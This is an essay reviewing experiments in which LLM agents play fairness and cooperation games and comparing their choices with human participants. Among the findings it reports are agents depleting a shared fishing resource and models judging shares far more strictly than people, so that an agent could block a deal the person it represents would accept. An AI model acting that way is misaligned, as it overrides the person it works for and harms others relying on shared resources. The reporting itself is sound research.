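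Someone who saw only DeepSeek-R1's larger offers might mistake strategy for fairness. As a dictator, it gave almost nothing. As a proposer, its most common offer was one rupee, but it often offered much more, and its written reasoning dealt with how little it could offer without being refused.

The experiment also tested the effect of wording directly. Adding one sentence that told the model to imitate human behaviour raised the offers of seven of the ten models. Most of these models were already offering more than the villagers had, so the sentence tended to make their offers less like those of people. Nearly all the models offered less when told that they already owned 493 rupees, while prior earnings had made no significant difference to what people in India offered.

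### Matching the human average

A researcher could try to get around all this by checking the agents against human data. If a group of agents produces the same result as a group of people, both may be following the same norm. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They repeated an earlier experiment with people, this time having LLM agents on a network repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. From nine models, they picked a version of Llama 4 because its average was closest to the human average.

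On a grid where each player had four neighbours, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, and the agents in 29 per cent. In both groups cooperation fell early on and then levelled off. People's cooperation rates varied more, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points against 7 for the agents, so the simulation had few of the very cooperative or very selfish players found among people. People and agents also responded differently to what their neighbours had just done.

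The researchers then replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random. On both fixed networks they tested, the group's cooperation now rose and fell more closely in step with the human curve. Random players follow no norm, so a better group-level match is not evidence of a more human motive.

### The shared lake, two years later

The fishing game of Piatti and colleagues had a similar problem with motives. In 2024 they ran it, along with two equivalent scenarios about a pasture and a polluted river, on fifteen models. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, and most of the others exhausted it almost at once. The agents did better with a prompt based on "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everyone did the same, and their improvement looked like moral reasoning.

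The prompt's wording suggests a simpler explanation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that each agent's prompt included a warning that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. That amount was the sustainable limit, which the agents otherwise had to work out for themselves.

Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, repeated the experiments with newer, smaller models. The prompt helped again, but they traced the gain mainly to the number in it rather than the moral principle. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. Van Erven and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* likewise found that older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. Much of the apparent greed in 2024 was probably bad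 arithmetic. Silverio and colleagues also found that a model with only 14 billion parameters could now sustain the resource, so the original finding that only the largest models manage it is out of date.

Piatti and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish fisher has to leave enough fish for later months, so an agent can do the arithmetic well without being fair.

Their equality score can't fill the gap, because it doesn't account for how many people each catch feeds. Suppose the catches are 30, 5, 5, 5 and 5 tons. The large catch differs from each of the others by 25 tons, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the differences add up to 8 × 25 = 200. Dividing by 2 × 5 × 50 = 500 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.4, and so an equality score of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Yet if the fisher with 30 tons feeds a household of six and the others live alone, everyone gets 5 tons. Catches of 10 tons each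 would score a perfect 1 but leave the large household with a sixth as much per person as the others.

Agents can also score high on equality while destroying the resource they share. When the agents ran on Llama-3-70B, the resource collapsed after the first month in every run, but they averaged 0.91 for equality because they had taken nearly equal shares. Piatti and colleagues also reported survival and efficiency because they knew that no single number could describe a whole run, but none of their measures takes account of need.

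The equality score did fall, from 0.94 to 0.72, when the researchers added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. They could call the newcomer's behaviour greedy because they had written its instructions. An agent with unknown goals might have made the same catches because it had a larger household.

### Equal splits as a shortcut

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) found in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* that an equal split can be a way for agents to avoid a conversation, even though it seems to be the clearest sign of fairness an agent can give. In their game, two agents draw on a common pool of resources such as wood and stone. Each has private projects that need particular combinations of resources. The agents exchange messages and then place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, neither earns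 anything.

Suppose the pool holds 6 wood and 6 stone. One agent's project needs 4 wood and 2 stone, and the other's needs 2 wood and 4 stone. If each agent takes 3 wood and 3 stone, neither can finish its project, while an unequal split lets both finish.

The agents asked for equal quantities of a resource in 12.5 per cent of 2,880 rounds. In about half of these rounds, another division would have earned the pair more, which Yao and colleagues call "perfunctory fairness". To find the cause, they showed both agents in one pairing of models each other's projects before the agents talked. Perfunctory fairness fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds. Agents firmly committed to equal quantities should have kept splitting equally, so these agents had probably been doing so because it was easy and safe.

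Most agent-only studies lack this kind of manipulation, but it does not rule out one alternative. A person who thinks shares should match needs would also stop splitting equally once she knew the needs. The result therefore counts against a norm of equal quantities but not against a norm of need.

It may also be unfair to call some of the splits "perfunctory". Yao and colleagues judge a division by the pair's combined reward. Where the two agents' goals conflict, the best total can leave one agent with much less than the other, and an agent might reasonably prefer an equal split. Agents who cared about both the total and each other could take turns at getting the larger reward. But the larger reward changed hands between consecutive rounds only 16 per cent of the time, and the agents alternated throughout all four rounds in only 2 per cent of games. This supports the idea that the agents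 were taking a shortcut, but Yao and colleagues tested no human pairs, so nobody knows whether people would have done better.

### What such games do establish

The premise that moves don't reveal their cause is true of a single record of play, but less true of a series of games in which a researcher changes one thing at a time. AI agents have advantages over people in such a series, because they can start every run with no memory of the last one, and a researcher can repeat a condition 150 times at little cost. If adding one sentence changes the offers, the researcher knows that the sentence caused the change. The experiments above may not have found a fairness norm, but they ruled some out. Gemma can hardly have been following a rule of equal shares if its offers fell by 24 points when the opponent changed to a person.

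The games can also prove that a failure is possible. If agents running on a certain model exhaust a lake in even one game, that refutes the claim that such agents will always look after a shared resource. A company about to let them share a budget would want to know that, but the game doesn't show how often the failure would occur in the company's own system.

Comparisons between models are also useful, though they hold only for the versions and prompts tested. In the most competitive setting of Yao and colleagues' game, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent paired with a GPT-5 mini agent earned 80 per cent of the best possible joint reward. Two Sonnet agents earned 64 per cent and two GPT-5 mini agents 68 per cent, a difference that no study of people could have shown. Such rankings go out of date quickly, however. The 14-billion-parameter model in the lake game has already made the 2024 ranking out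 of date.

Levitt and List (2007) are quite critical of human experiments in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, but they similarly allow that it may not matter whether a result generalises if the purpose is a clean first test of a theory.

### Human games don't travel well either

A defender of agent-only studies can base an objection on Levitt and List's criticism. If games with people also predict behaviour outside the laboratory poorly, it seems unreasonable to reject agent-only games for that reason and recommend human ones instead.

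Levitt and List describe a person's utility from an action a as the sum of a moral part M and a wealth part W:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

The stake v affects both parts. The social norm against the action, n, and the scrutiny the person is under, s, affect only the moral part. In a laboratory, people know that an experimenter is recording what they do, so s is high and they tend to act more generously than they would elsewhere. Levitt and List add that context and who chooses to take part also matter.

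Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez directly tested whether people's decisions in games are linked to their behaviour outside them. Their 363 participants played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On another day, as they left the laboratory, each met a stranger who asked them to help with boxes, lend a phone or make a donation. The participants didn't know that this was part of the study. Of 48 correlations between a decision in the games and behaviour outside, one was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

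The study could easily have missed weak links, because each outdoor situation involved only 44 to 73 people. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to count as significant. The published version, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), *On the external validity of social preference games*, also pooled earlier research. About 40 per cent of the correlations reported in that research were significant, and the average was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation between people.

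Researchers seldom say what a game should predict, which is part of the difficulty. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 papers from the leading economics journals that used such games without field data. Two thirds named at least one real setting to which the results might apply. Among papers using the ultimatum game, 42 per cent did, and the settings they named ranged from labour relations to sibling rivalry.

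The most useful evidence comes from *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023). The study used four versions of the dictator game, each closer than the last to a real request for a donation. Days later, the participants met a charity collector on a university square. The paper reports how closely giving in each game correlated with giving on the square.

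| Version of the game | Correlation with the real donation |
|---|---|
| Standard game with another student | 0.21 |
| A charity receives the money | slightly lower |
| The participant also earns the money first | about 0.58 |
| The participant also gives it to a collector face to face | 0.65 |

A person's choice in the standard game accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in donations, compared with about 42 per cent for a choice in the last version. The overall improvement is large, although different people played the later versions and the order in which the researchers added the features may have affected how much each one seemed to contribute. The improvement did not extend to a second real situation, in which the same people received an email about volunteering.

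All these correlations measure whether individuals who are generous in the game are also generous outside it. Even if they aren't, a game could still show the direction of an effect correctly, for example that people offer more when the other side can refuse. This is a fair defence of laboratory games, though effects don't always carry over from one group of people to another.

Khadjavi and Lange (2013), in *Prisoners and their dilemma*, compared how women in prison and students played the same prisoner's dilemma. The study therefore compares groups of players, not laboratory and field settings. When both players moved at the same time, 56 per cent of the prisoners and 37 per cent of the students cooperated, according to Reason's *Study*, a magazine report on the experiment. When one player moved first, students in that role cooperated more than when both moved at the same time, but prisoners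 did not. Researchers who tested only students and assumed that prisoners would play the same way would have been wrong.

The objection is therefore right about human games, but it doesn't justify relying on agent-only ones. To draw conclusions from an agent-only game about people who live with an AI system, a researcher has to assume that agents behave like people and that the game resembles those people's situation. Putting people into the same game removes only the first assumption. Students who split 10 points an experimenter has just given them may be no better guide to a job applicant's reaction than an LLM is. The applicant has spent an evening on a CV, needs the work and has to deal with a company's reply. Her position is more like the later versions of Wang and Navarro-Martinez's game than the first. A study that reproduced those features could provide evidence about hiring, but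 the volunteering result gives reason not to assume that its findings would also hold for loans or school places.

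## Whether AI agents can stand in for people in fairness studies

Some researchers openly use AI agents as stand-ins for people, prompting or training each agent to answer as a particular person or kind of person would. If these simulated participants were accurate enough, much of the case against agent-only studies would no longer hold. A company could, for example, ask simulated versions of its 300 applicants whether the shortlist was fair.

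The case against using only AI agents in fairness studies depends on the assumption that agents judge fairness differently from people. Three studies test this assumption by comparing agents and people on the same task.

### Judging a share of treasure

*Fair Like Us?* uses criteria from the mathematics of fair division. Suppose, for example, that three siblings inherit a painting, a clock and two lamps. Ana values the painting at 8, the clock at 4 and each lamp at 3, so the whole inheritance is worth 18 to her. One sibling will get the painting, another the clock, and the third both lamps.

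- A share is envy-free if its owner values no other share more highly. For Ana, only the painting is envy-free.
- A share is proportional if its owner values it at no less than 1/n of the whole, where n is the number of people. Ana's threshold is 18/3 = 6, so the two lamps are enough, though she would still envy whoever has the painting.
- The maximin share is the most that someone can guarantee herself if she divides everything into n lots and then receives the worst one. Ana's best division is painting, clock, and two lamps, where the worst lot is worth 4. The clock therefore gives her the maximin share but not a proportional one.

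Each criterion implies the next, as long as the value of a share is the sum of the values of its items. If Ana values no other share more than her own, hers must be worth at least the average of the three, which is 6. The worst of three lots can't be worth more than their average.

The clock example satisfies two looser versions, envy-freeness up to one item and proportionality up to one item. The first allows envy that would disappear if one item were removed from the other share. The second allows a share that would be proportional with one more item.

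The study reused answers from 150 people, mostly in the US and Canada. Each played one of four pirates dividing ten objects, with random values between $1 and $50, and judged ten divisions. Depending on the version, they answered either whether the pirate found the share acceptable or whether the pirate wanted to swap with somebody else. The researchers counted a refusal to swap as judging the share fair. They then ran 150 copies of each LLM, paired each copy with one person, and gave it that person's ten questions in the same order.

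The models gave the same answer as the person they were paired with in 55 to 67 per cent of cases, while a coin toss would match about half. No model could have scored 100 per cent, because people disagreed about identical divisions. If three out of four people accept a share, a model that always accepts it matches only 75 per cent of them. But even the models' most common answer matched people's most common answer on only 60 to 82 per cent of questions.

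More capable models did no better. Phi-4, which has only 14 billion parameters, came closest to people on both measures. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, matched 61 per cent of individual answers. The table gives the percentage of shares that people and four of the models judged fair. The shares in the maximin column were all smaller than a proportional share.

| | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Proportional up to one item | Envy-free up to one item |
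|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81 | 66 | 46 | 48 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82 | 58 | 42 | 42 | 34 |
| Phi-4 | 97 | 64 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 48 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100 | 47 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4 |

People and models put the criteria in much the same order, but most models are far stricter. People accepted a maximin share in nearly half of their answers, while GPT-5.6-Terra did so in less than 1% of its answers. Dividing whole objects without any envy is often impossible, so an agent that insists on an envy-free share may block a deal that the person it represents would have accepted.

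DeepSeek-70B's percentages were close to the human ones, but many of its individual judgements differed from people's. When it could see only its own share, it turned down 30 per cent of the shares worth at least half of the treasure, which nearly all the people accepted. It also agreed with the paired people less often than Phi-4 did.

Some changes to the question had opposite effects on people and models. People judged 73 per cent of shares fair when asked whether the shares were acceptable, and 31 per cent when they could swap. For DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, the same change raised the figure from 25 to 46 per cent. A researcher who relied on the model to predict the effect of the wording would have got the direction wrong.

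When a swap would benefit both pirates, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it at least 80 per cent of the time. People also made about one in six of the available swaps that would help the other pirate but leave themselves worse off, and most of the models never did. Some of the people who made these swaps may have been generous, and some may have misread the list of values.

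Giving the models a personality helped inconsistently. When the prompt described it as a generous person, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate for maximin shares in one version of the task rose from 0 to 35 per cent, but its acceptance rate for shares worth half or more of the total fell from 100 to 37 per cent.

The researchers also fine-tuned two models on 1,190 of the human answers and tested them on the other 310. Phi-4 improved on the question about acceptable shares, but only by answering yes every time, which was the most common human answer, so it no longer distinguished between fair and unfair shares. Gemma 3's accuracy on swaps fell by more than 40 per cent. A larger set of human answers might work better, and the researchers limit their conclusion to the data that exist now.

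The task leaves out need and merit, so the models' strictness might not carry over to decisions where these matter. However, the general pattern held when the story was about siblings, competitors or refugees instead of pirates, so the strictness was not just an effect of the pirate story.

### Paying to punish

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, studied what people and agents will give up to punish unfairness towards somebody else. In their version of the third-party punishment game, one player splits 30 points with another, from 15:15 to 20:10. An onlooker with 10 points can then give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to wipe out everything the first player kept. Each participant played the onlooker in all 60 combinations of split and points to give up.

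The main experiment had 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults, and a follow-up had 142 more. Liu and colleagues created a matching agent for each of the 1,017 on each of four models, for a total of 4,068 agents. Every agent's prompt contained one person's age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires.

People punished more often as the split became more unequal and less often as the price of punishing rose. The agents' response to unfairness was close to all-or-nothing. They mostly accepted a 15:15 split, but their rate of punishment jumped at 16:14 and then stayed high. Higher prices also deterred the agents less than they deterred people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more often when punishment cost more.

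If an onlooker gives up 9 points to punish a 16:14 split, the three players end up with 0, 14 and 1 points, a far more unequal result than the split she objected to. Someone who weighed the offence against the points lost would probably let it pass, but the agents behaved more as if they had a simple rule that every unequal split deserves punishment.

One possible reason is that an agent has no use for the points it gives up, but the people had very little at stake too. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the onlooker's 10 points were worth 0.1 yuan, and people were still more likely to hold back when the price was high.

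Liu and colleagues also had participants rate their feelings during the game. This made people more likely to punish, and it had a larger effect on three of the four models. The researchers conclude that LLMs use something like emotion to guide their decisions. A simpler explanation may be that a question about feelings changes the text the model is continuing, and human writing about anger often leads on to retaliation. Either way, this is a practical problem for anyone using simulated participants, because an extra question that has a modest effect on people can have a much bigger one on agents.

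These models are now old, having been released between January 2024 and May 2025. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, responded more to the price than the other two and behaved more like people overall. Newer models may behave even more like people.

A difference between the tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the treasure study, in which reasoning models were no closer to people. Weighing a price against a benefit is partly calculation, which models have got better at. But how small a share someone should put up with can't be calculated, and a model that reasons better may only apply a strict standard more consistently.

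### Choosing a principle of justice

The philosopher John Rawls argued that fair principles are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer turned this into the classic experiment that Deck and colleagues later repeated with AI agents. The students learned four principles for distributing income:

- make the lowest income as high as possible;
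- make the average as high as possible;
- make the average as high as possible above a guaranteed floor;
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between rich and poor.

The students first practised alone. They chose a principle, drew one of five income classes at random, and received a dollar for every $10,000 of that class's income. Each group then had to agree unanimously on one principle, which determined its members' pay at higher stakes. If a group could not agree, a random draw settled the pay.

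Deck and colleagues treat the replication as a translation, without assuming that an agent is equivalent to a student. They sort the choices this requires into four layers so that other researchers can see what might have affected the result.

| Layer | Human experiment | Agent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | What a student already knows | The underlying model |
| Ontological (what kind of thing the participant is) | A student's personality, memory and language | A role description, a memory of limited length, and the language of the prompt |
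| Interactional | Free discussion | Turns in random order, for up to ten rounds |
| Interventional | Spoken instructions and real money | Written prompts and a bank balance that exists only as text |

Some parts of a study of people translate literally to AI agents. For other parts, researchers have to spell out something that people do without instruction, such as taking turns to speak. Each choice about how to do this gives researchers another opportunity to adjust the set-up until the agents produce the desired result, which Deck and colleagues call "translation hacking".

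In the main comparison, agents using three of Google's Gemini models favoured a guaranteed floor even more often than the students did. Deck and colleagues then tried other models and languages to see how much those choices mattered.

| | Highest minimum | Highest average | Average with floor | Average with limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (34 groups) | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
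| Gemini agents (33) | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Agents on other US models (33) | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Agents on Chinese models (33) | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini agents with Spanish roles (34) | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

The evidence that agents agree more than people is weaker than it looks. Agents agreed in 29 of 33 groups and students in 23 of 34, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference. The individual rankings also suggest more agreement among agents, since the Gemini agents moved towards their group's choice more than the students did. But agents on the other US models agreed about as often as the students, so greater agreement isn't a general trait of AI agents.

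The differences between the agent groups matter more for whether agents can replace people. A researcher using the other US models would have reported a distribution very like the human one, while one using the Chinese models would have concluded that people care far more about the worst-off than the students did. Neither could have known which result to believe without the data from the 34 groups of students.

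### A survey of other games

Agents and people also diverge outside fairness tasks. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) surveys fifteen studies of strategic games from 2022 to 2026. LLMs generally made more equal offers than people in bargaining games and cooperated more in prisoner's dilemmas, in one case 65 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for people. In games where players guess what others will guess, LLMs came closer to the theoretical solution than people did. One exception is the survey's largest comparison, in which Mei and colleagues drew on 88,595 people and found the models' play statistically indistinguishable, on average, from a random person's.

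Teo proposes a single explanation for the differences:

human choice = theoretical solution + δ

LLM choice = theoretical solution

δ is the difference between the textbook solution and what people do because their ability to calculate is limited. LLMs are trained on textbooks, so for well-known games they can reproduce the solution without δ.

Teo's account fits the guessing contests but not the bargaining games. In the dictator game, the theoretical solution for a player who cares only about money is to give nothing, so on Teo's account LLMs should give less than people do, but in the survey they give more.

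The survey supports the claim that agents often play differently from people, but not any firm claim about how much their play differs or why. Teo took most of the findings from abstracts and could rarely work out the size of a difference, and two of the studies in the table had no human players.

### The case for simulated participants

Supporters of simulated participants can point to much larger tests. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, used three LLMs to repeat 156 published experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects (the effects of a single factor), but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Deck and colleagues cite a similar study in marketing research, in which Yeykelis and colleagues reproduced 76 per cent of main effects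 and 68 per cent of interactions.

These rates are impressive, perhaps suspiciously so. Deck and colleagues also mention a well-known project that repeated 100 psychology experiments with new human participants and failed to reproduce the original results in more than half of them. The sets of experiments differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, a good stand-in for people should fail to reproduce a published result whenever new people would, and a model trained on the original paper might reproduce it anyway.

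The best answer to this worry comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a *Nature* study by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before the model's training data ended, so memorization can't fully explain it. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects.

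Other researchers try to simulate particular individuals. *Fair Like Us?* credits Park and colleagues with using interviews to build agents that predicted people's later answers and behaviour with roughly 85 per cent accuracy. How good that is depends on how consistent people are. If people repeat their own answers only 85 per cent of the time when asked the same questions again, no simulation can be expected to do much better. An agent built from a person's history should also be a better stand-in than one built only from her age and gender.

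In a 2025 article from Stanford University, Anthis expected that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. There is little sign of them so far in fairness judgements. GPT-5.6-Terra, which is newer than that forecast, accepted almost none of the maximin shares on which people were evenly split. However, it had no interviews to draw on, and nobody appears to have tested interview-based agents on the same divisions.

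### From average effects to contested judgements

A simulation can succeed by the standards of these large tests and still be badly wrong about fairness. In the treasure study, people accepted envy-free shares more often than proportional ones, and proportional ones more often than maximin shares. The models showed the same pattern, so they would pass a test of whether they reproduced the effect. But someone who used GPT-5.6-Terra to predict whether people would accept a maximin share would have wrongly concluded that hardly anyone would.

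A high correlation can also be misleading, because it measures whether predictions rise and fall with the real effects and ignores their size. If three experiments shift people's answers by 2, 4 and 6 points and a simulation predicts 6, 12 and 18, the correlation is a perfect 1 although every prediction is three times too large. That error matters to a company that wants to know how many applicants will object to a new procedure. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects, and in the experiments that Cui and colleagues repeated, the models' effects were about two to three times as large as people's.

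Simulations also produce effects that people don't show. When the original experiment had found no significant effect, Cui and colleagues' models produced one 68 to 83 per cent of the time. Suppose a new effect has a 50 per cent chance of appearing with people, and a simulation produces it 77 per cent of the time when people show it and 75 per cent of the time when they don't. A positive simulation result then raises that chance to only 51 per cent.

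That calculation somewhat understates the value of simulations, because some of the original experiments may have missed small but real effects, and the size of a predicted effect can be informative even when its presence isn't. But it still means that a significant result from simulated participants is weak evidence that people would show any effect.

It is particularly hard for AI agents to stand in for people in fairness studies. Cui and colleagues report lower replication rates for experiments on sensitive subjects such as race, gender and ethics. In the treasure study, the models agreed with people most about very large or very small shares, where people also agreed most with one another. The models were least reliable about the shares that people disagreed on, which are the ones a researcher would most need to ask about.

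AI agents can match people's average behaviour without reproducing the differences between people. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, gave 17 LLMs an ultimatum game offer of €8 out of €40. The models accepted it 80.0 per cent of the time, and 2,087 people had accepted it 81.0 per cent of the time. But people's decisions depended on how selfish they were, as measured by a personality test. Prompting the models to be more or less selfish changed the reasons they gave but barely changed how often they accepted. The simulation therefore could not have shown which people would accept the offer.

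*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that when small changes to the wording of questions greatly changed their meaning, the models' answers differed noticeably from people's. This happened even with Centaur, which its developers had fine-tuned on people's responses in psychological experiments. Judgments about fairness often depend on such details. An applicant may think it fair for a company to prefer candidates with experience but unfair for it to prefer candidates with unbroken experience, because the second rule counts against people who took time off to raise children.

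Schröder and colleagues recommend checking LLMs against human answers in every new application. This undermines the main reason for simulating people with LLMs, because researchers save less if they must question people first.

### Mixing simulated and real answers

Researchers may still be able to recruit fewer people by adding simulated participants. *Large Language Models* (2024), which treats simulation as a problem in econometrics, concludes that simulated participants can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) also regard full replacement as unreliable, and they work out when combining human answers with model predictions gives more precise results than human answers alone.

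One such method starts with the model's average and corrects it by the error that the human answers reveal:

estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (human answer − prediction) for the cases that people judged

Suppose a model judges 1,000 divisions and accepts 20 per cent. People judge a random 100 of these and accept 46 per cent, while the model accepted 22 per cent of the same 100. Adding the 24-point difference to the model's 20 per cent gives an estimate that people would accept 44 per cent of all 1,000. The model's strictness does not bias this estimate.

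The result is also more precise if the model's predictions track human answers closely enough from case to case that the differences between them vary less than the human answers themselves. The researcher then needs fewer people. But if a model rejects every share, its prediction is always 0, so the difference is just the human answer and the predictions don't improve precision. GPT-5.6-Terra rejected nearly every maximin share. It would be more useful for questions where it agrees with some people and not others for the right reasons, but a researcher can only find those questions by asking people.

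Simulated answers can also help researchers design a study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to improve an experiment before people take part in it. An error at that stage does little harm, because the results still come from the human participants.

### Matching opinion and being right

Even if future models overcome all these problems and predict people's fairness judgements perfectly, including those of minorities, the judgements could still be wrong. Deck and colleagues criticise research that treats agreement with most people as proof of sound morals, because what people approve of doesn't settle what they ought to approve of. A perfect simulation of a town where most residents favour excluding a minority from housing would reproduce their prejudice.

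The same point applies to the models' strictness. GPT-5.6-Terra refused shares that nearly half of the people accepted, so it failed to predict their choices, but its stricter standard might be morally defensible. *Fair Like Us?* therefore presents its results as a diagnosis and does not claim that any single criterion is right.

A study of how fairness norms work has to establish whether applicants regard a procedure as fair, and whether they will keep to a rule or abandon it once they see others break it. These are facts about the applicants, and the study has to get them right even if the applicants are mistaken about justice. A defender of agent-only research could object that asking people is pointless if their opinions don't determine what is fair, but that is true only for some questions, such as whether excluding a minority from housing is wrong.

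People may also have a claim to take part regardless of how accurately a simulation can predict their responses. An election would still be necessary even if a pollster could predict every vote, because voters give or withhold consent as well as express preferences. Similarly, if the company wants to say that the 300 applicants accepted its procedure, it may need to ask them, since a simulation could at best forecast that they would accept it.

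## How people apply fairness norms when a machine makes the decision

The case against relying on agent-only studies also depends on whether people apply different standards when a machine decides. Experimenters can test this by keeping the decision the same and changing only whether a person or a machine makes it.

### Paying people to guess the norm

Asking people what is fair reveals their personal opinions, but a norm in Bicchieri's sense also depends on what people think others approve of. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measure this shared judgement with a guessing game. Participants read about a choice and rate every possible action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly selected action matches the most common rating. A participant who sees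 nothing wrong with keeping all the money, but expects most people to condemn it, therefore has a better chance of earning the bonus by condemning it too. The scale has no neutral option because participants might all have picked it just to match one another.

The four ratings count as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. When Krupka and Weber asked about a dictator who gives away $3 of $10, 8 per cent of participants chose the lowest rating, 62 per cent the next, 26 per cent the next and 4 per cent the highest. The average is

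0.08 × (−1) + 0.62 × (−1/3) + 0.26 × (1/3) + 0.04 × 1 = −0.16

so this gift counts as slightly inappropriate. Krupka and Weber treat the norm as the whole set of such averages, N(a), with one for each action a. They assume that a person's utility is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

where V is the value she places on the money π(a) that the action earns her, and γ is how much she cares about the norm. Her choice depends on how far apart the actions are in appropriateness, so lowering every N(a) by the same amount would change nothing.

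In one test, Krupka and Weber compared the usual dictator game with a version in which both players start with $5 and the dictator may take some of the other's money. An $8–$2 split in the dictator's favor scored −0.44 if she gave $2 and −0.67 if she took $3. The equal split scored about 0.9 in both versions. They found that such differences helped predict how other people played for money.

The raters had no stake in the games they judged, but this may not matter much. In a follow-up study, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found that dictators, recipients and outsiders gave similar ratings.

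### Dividing £10 through an LLM

Niszczota and Antoniou used the method in both experiments of *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*. In September 2025 they asked a representative British sample to rate the 11 ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Of the 1,153 people in the analysis, 576 judged a person's decisions and 577 judged those of an LLM that a person had delegated the task to. The table gives approximate average ratings.

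| Given to the recipient | A person decides | An LLM decides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | −0.75 | −0.85 | −0.10 |
| £1 | −0.62 | −0.75 | −0.13 |
| £2 | −0.42 | −0.59 | −0.17 |
| £3 | −0.15 | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| £4 | 0.18 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| £5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| £6 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| £7 | 0.37 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| £8 | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| £9 | 0.17 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| £10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | +0.07 |

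Raters judged the equal split the most appropriate choice for both a person and an LLM. They judged eight of the 11 splits, those giving £0 to £7, significantly less appropriate when the LLM made them. Giving £4 was rated slightly appropriate for a person and just below zero on the scale for the LLM.

Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people disapprove of low offers from an LLM and expect it to be more equitable than a person. However, when an LLM made the decision instead of a person, the rating of the equal split fell about as much as the ratings of the selfish splits. The gap in ratings between giving £5 and giving £4 was about 0.6 for both the person and the LLM, and the gap between giving £5 and giving nothing was slightly smaller for the LLM. In Krupka and Weber's formula, the norm therefore gives an LLM no more reason to avoid a selfish split than it gives a person. The ratings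 look more like disapproval of a machine making the decision at all, combined with some tolerance for very generous machines.

The instructions may explain the tolerance. Raters read that the LLM itself would receive the £10 and keep whatever it did not give away. Software has no use for £10, which could be why nearly twice as many people gave the top rating to handing over the full amount when an LLM was the dictator. A company's hiring agent differs because any money it saves goes to the company.

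### Refusing a machine's offer

The second experiment, in October 2025, used a representative American sample, with 1,505 people in the analysis. They judged how appropriate it would be for the responder in an ultimatum game to reject each possible offer out of $10. Depending on the group, both players were people, an LLM made the offer, or an LLM responded to it.

Rejecting an offer of more than half the money was rated more appropriate when an LLM had made the offer than when a person had. The ratings were 0.12 to 0.17 higher for offers of $6 to $10, while the differences for offers of $5 or less were not significant. The paper's abstract omits this limit, stating that it is more appropriate to reject offers from machines than from people. Rejecting the generous offers was still rated inappropriate even when an LLM had made them. Rejecting $8, for example, scored about −0.56 if a person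 had offered it and −0.41 if an LLM had.

Niszczota and Antoniou had expected the largest difference for low offers. They suggest that an LLM is unfair to the person it represents when it gives away most of the money. Raters may also have seen such a generous offer as a malfunction, or felt that refusing a machine's offer would not insult anyone.

When the LLM was the responder, raters judged its rejections about as appropriate as a person's. Niszczota and Antoniou infer that people don't object to machines enforcing fairness. That is reasonable, but the sample could have missed a mild objection. Before correction for the number of tests, raters found it slightly less appropriate for an LLM than for a person to reject an offer of $0 or $2.

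People's standards for machines therefore seem to depend on the machine's role, so a researcher could not get the ratings for an LLM by lowering all the human ratings from the ultimatum game by a fixed amount.

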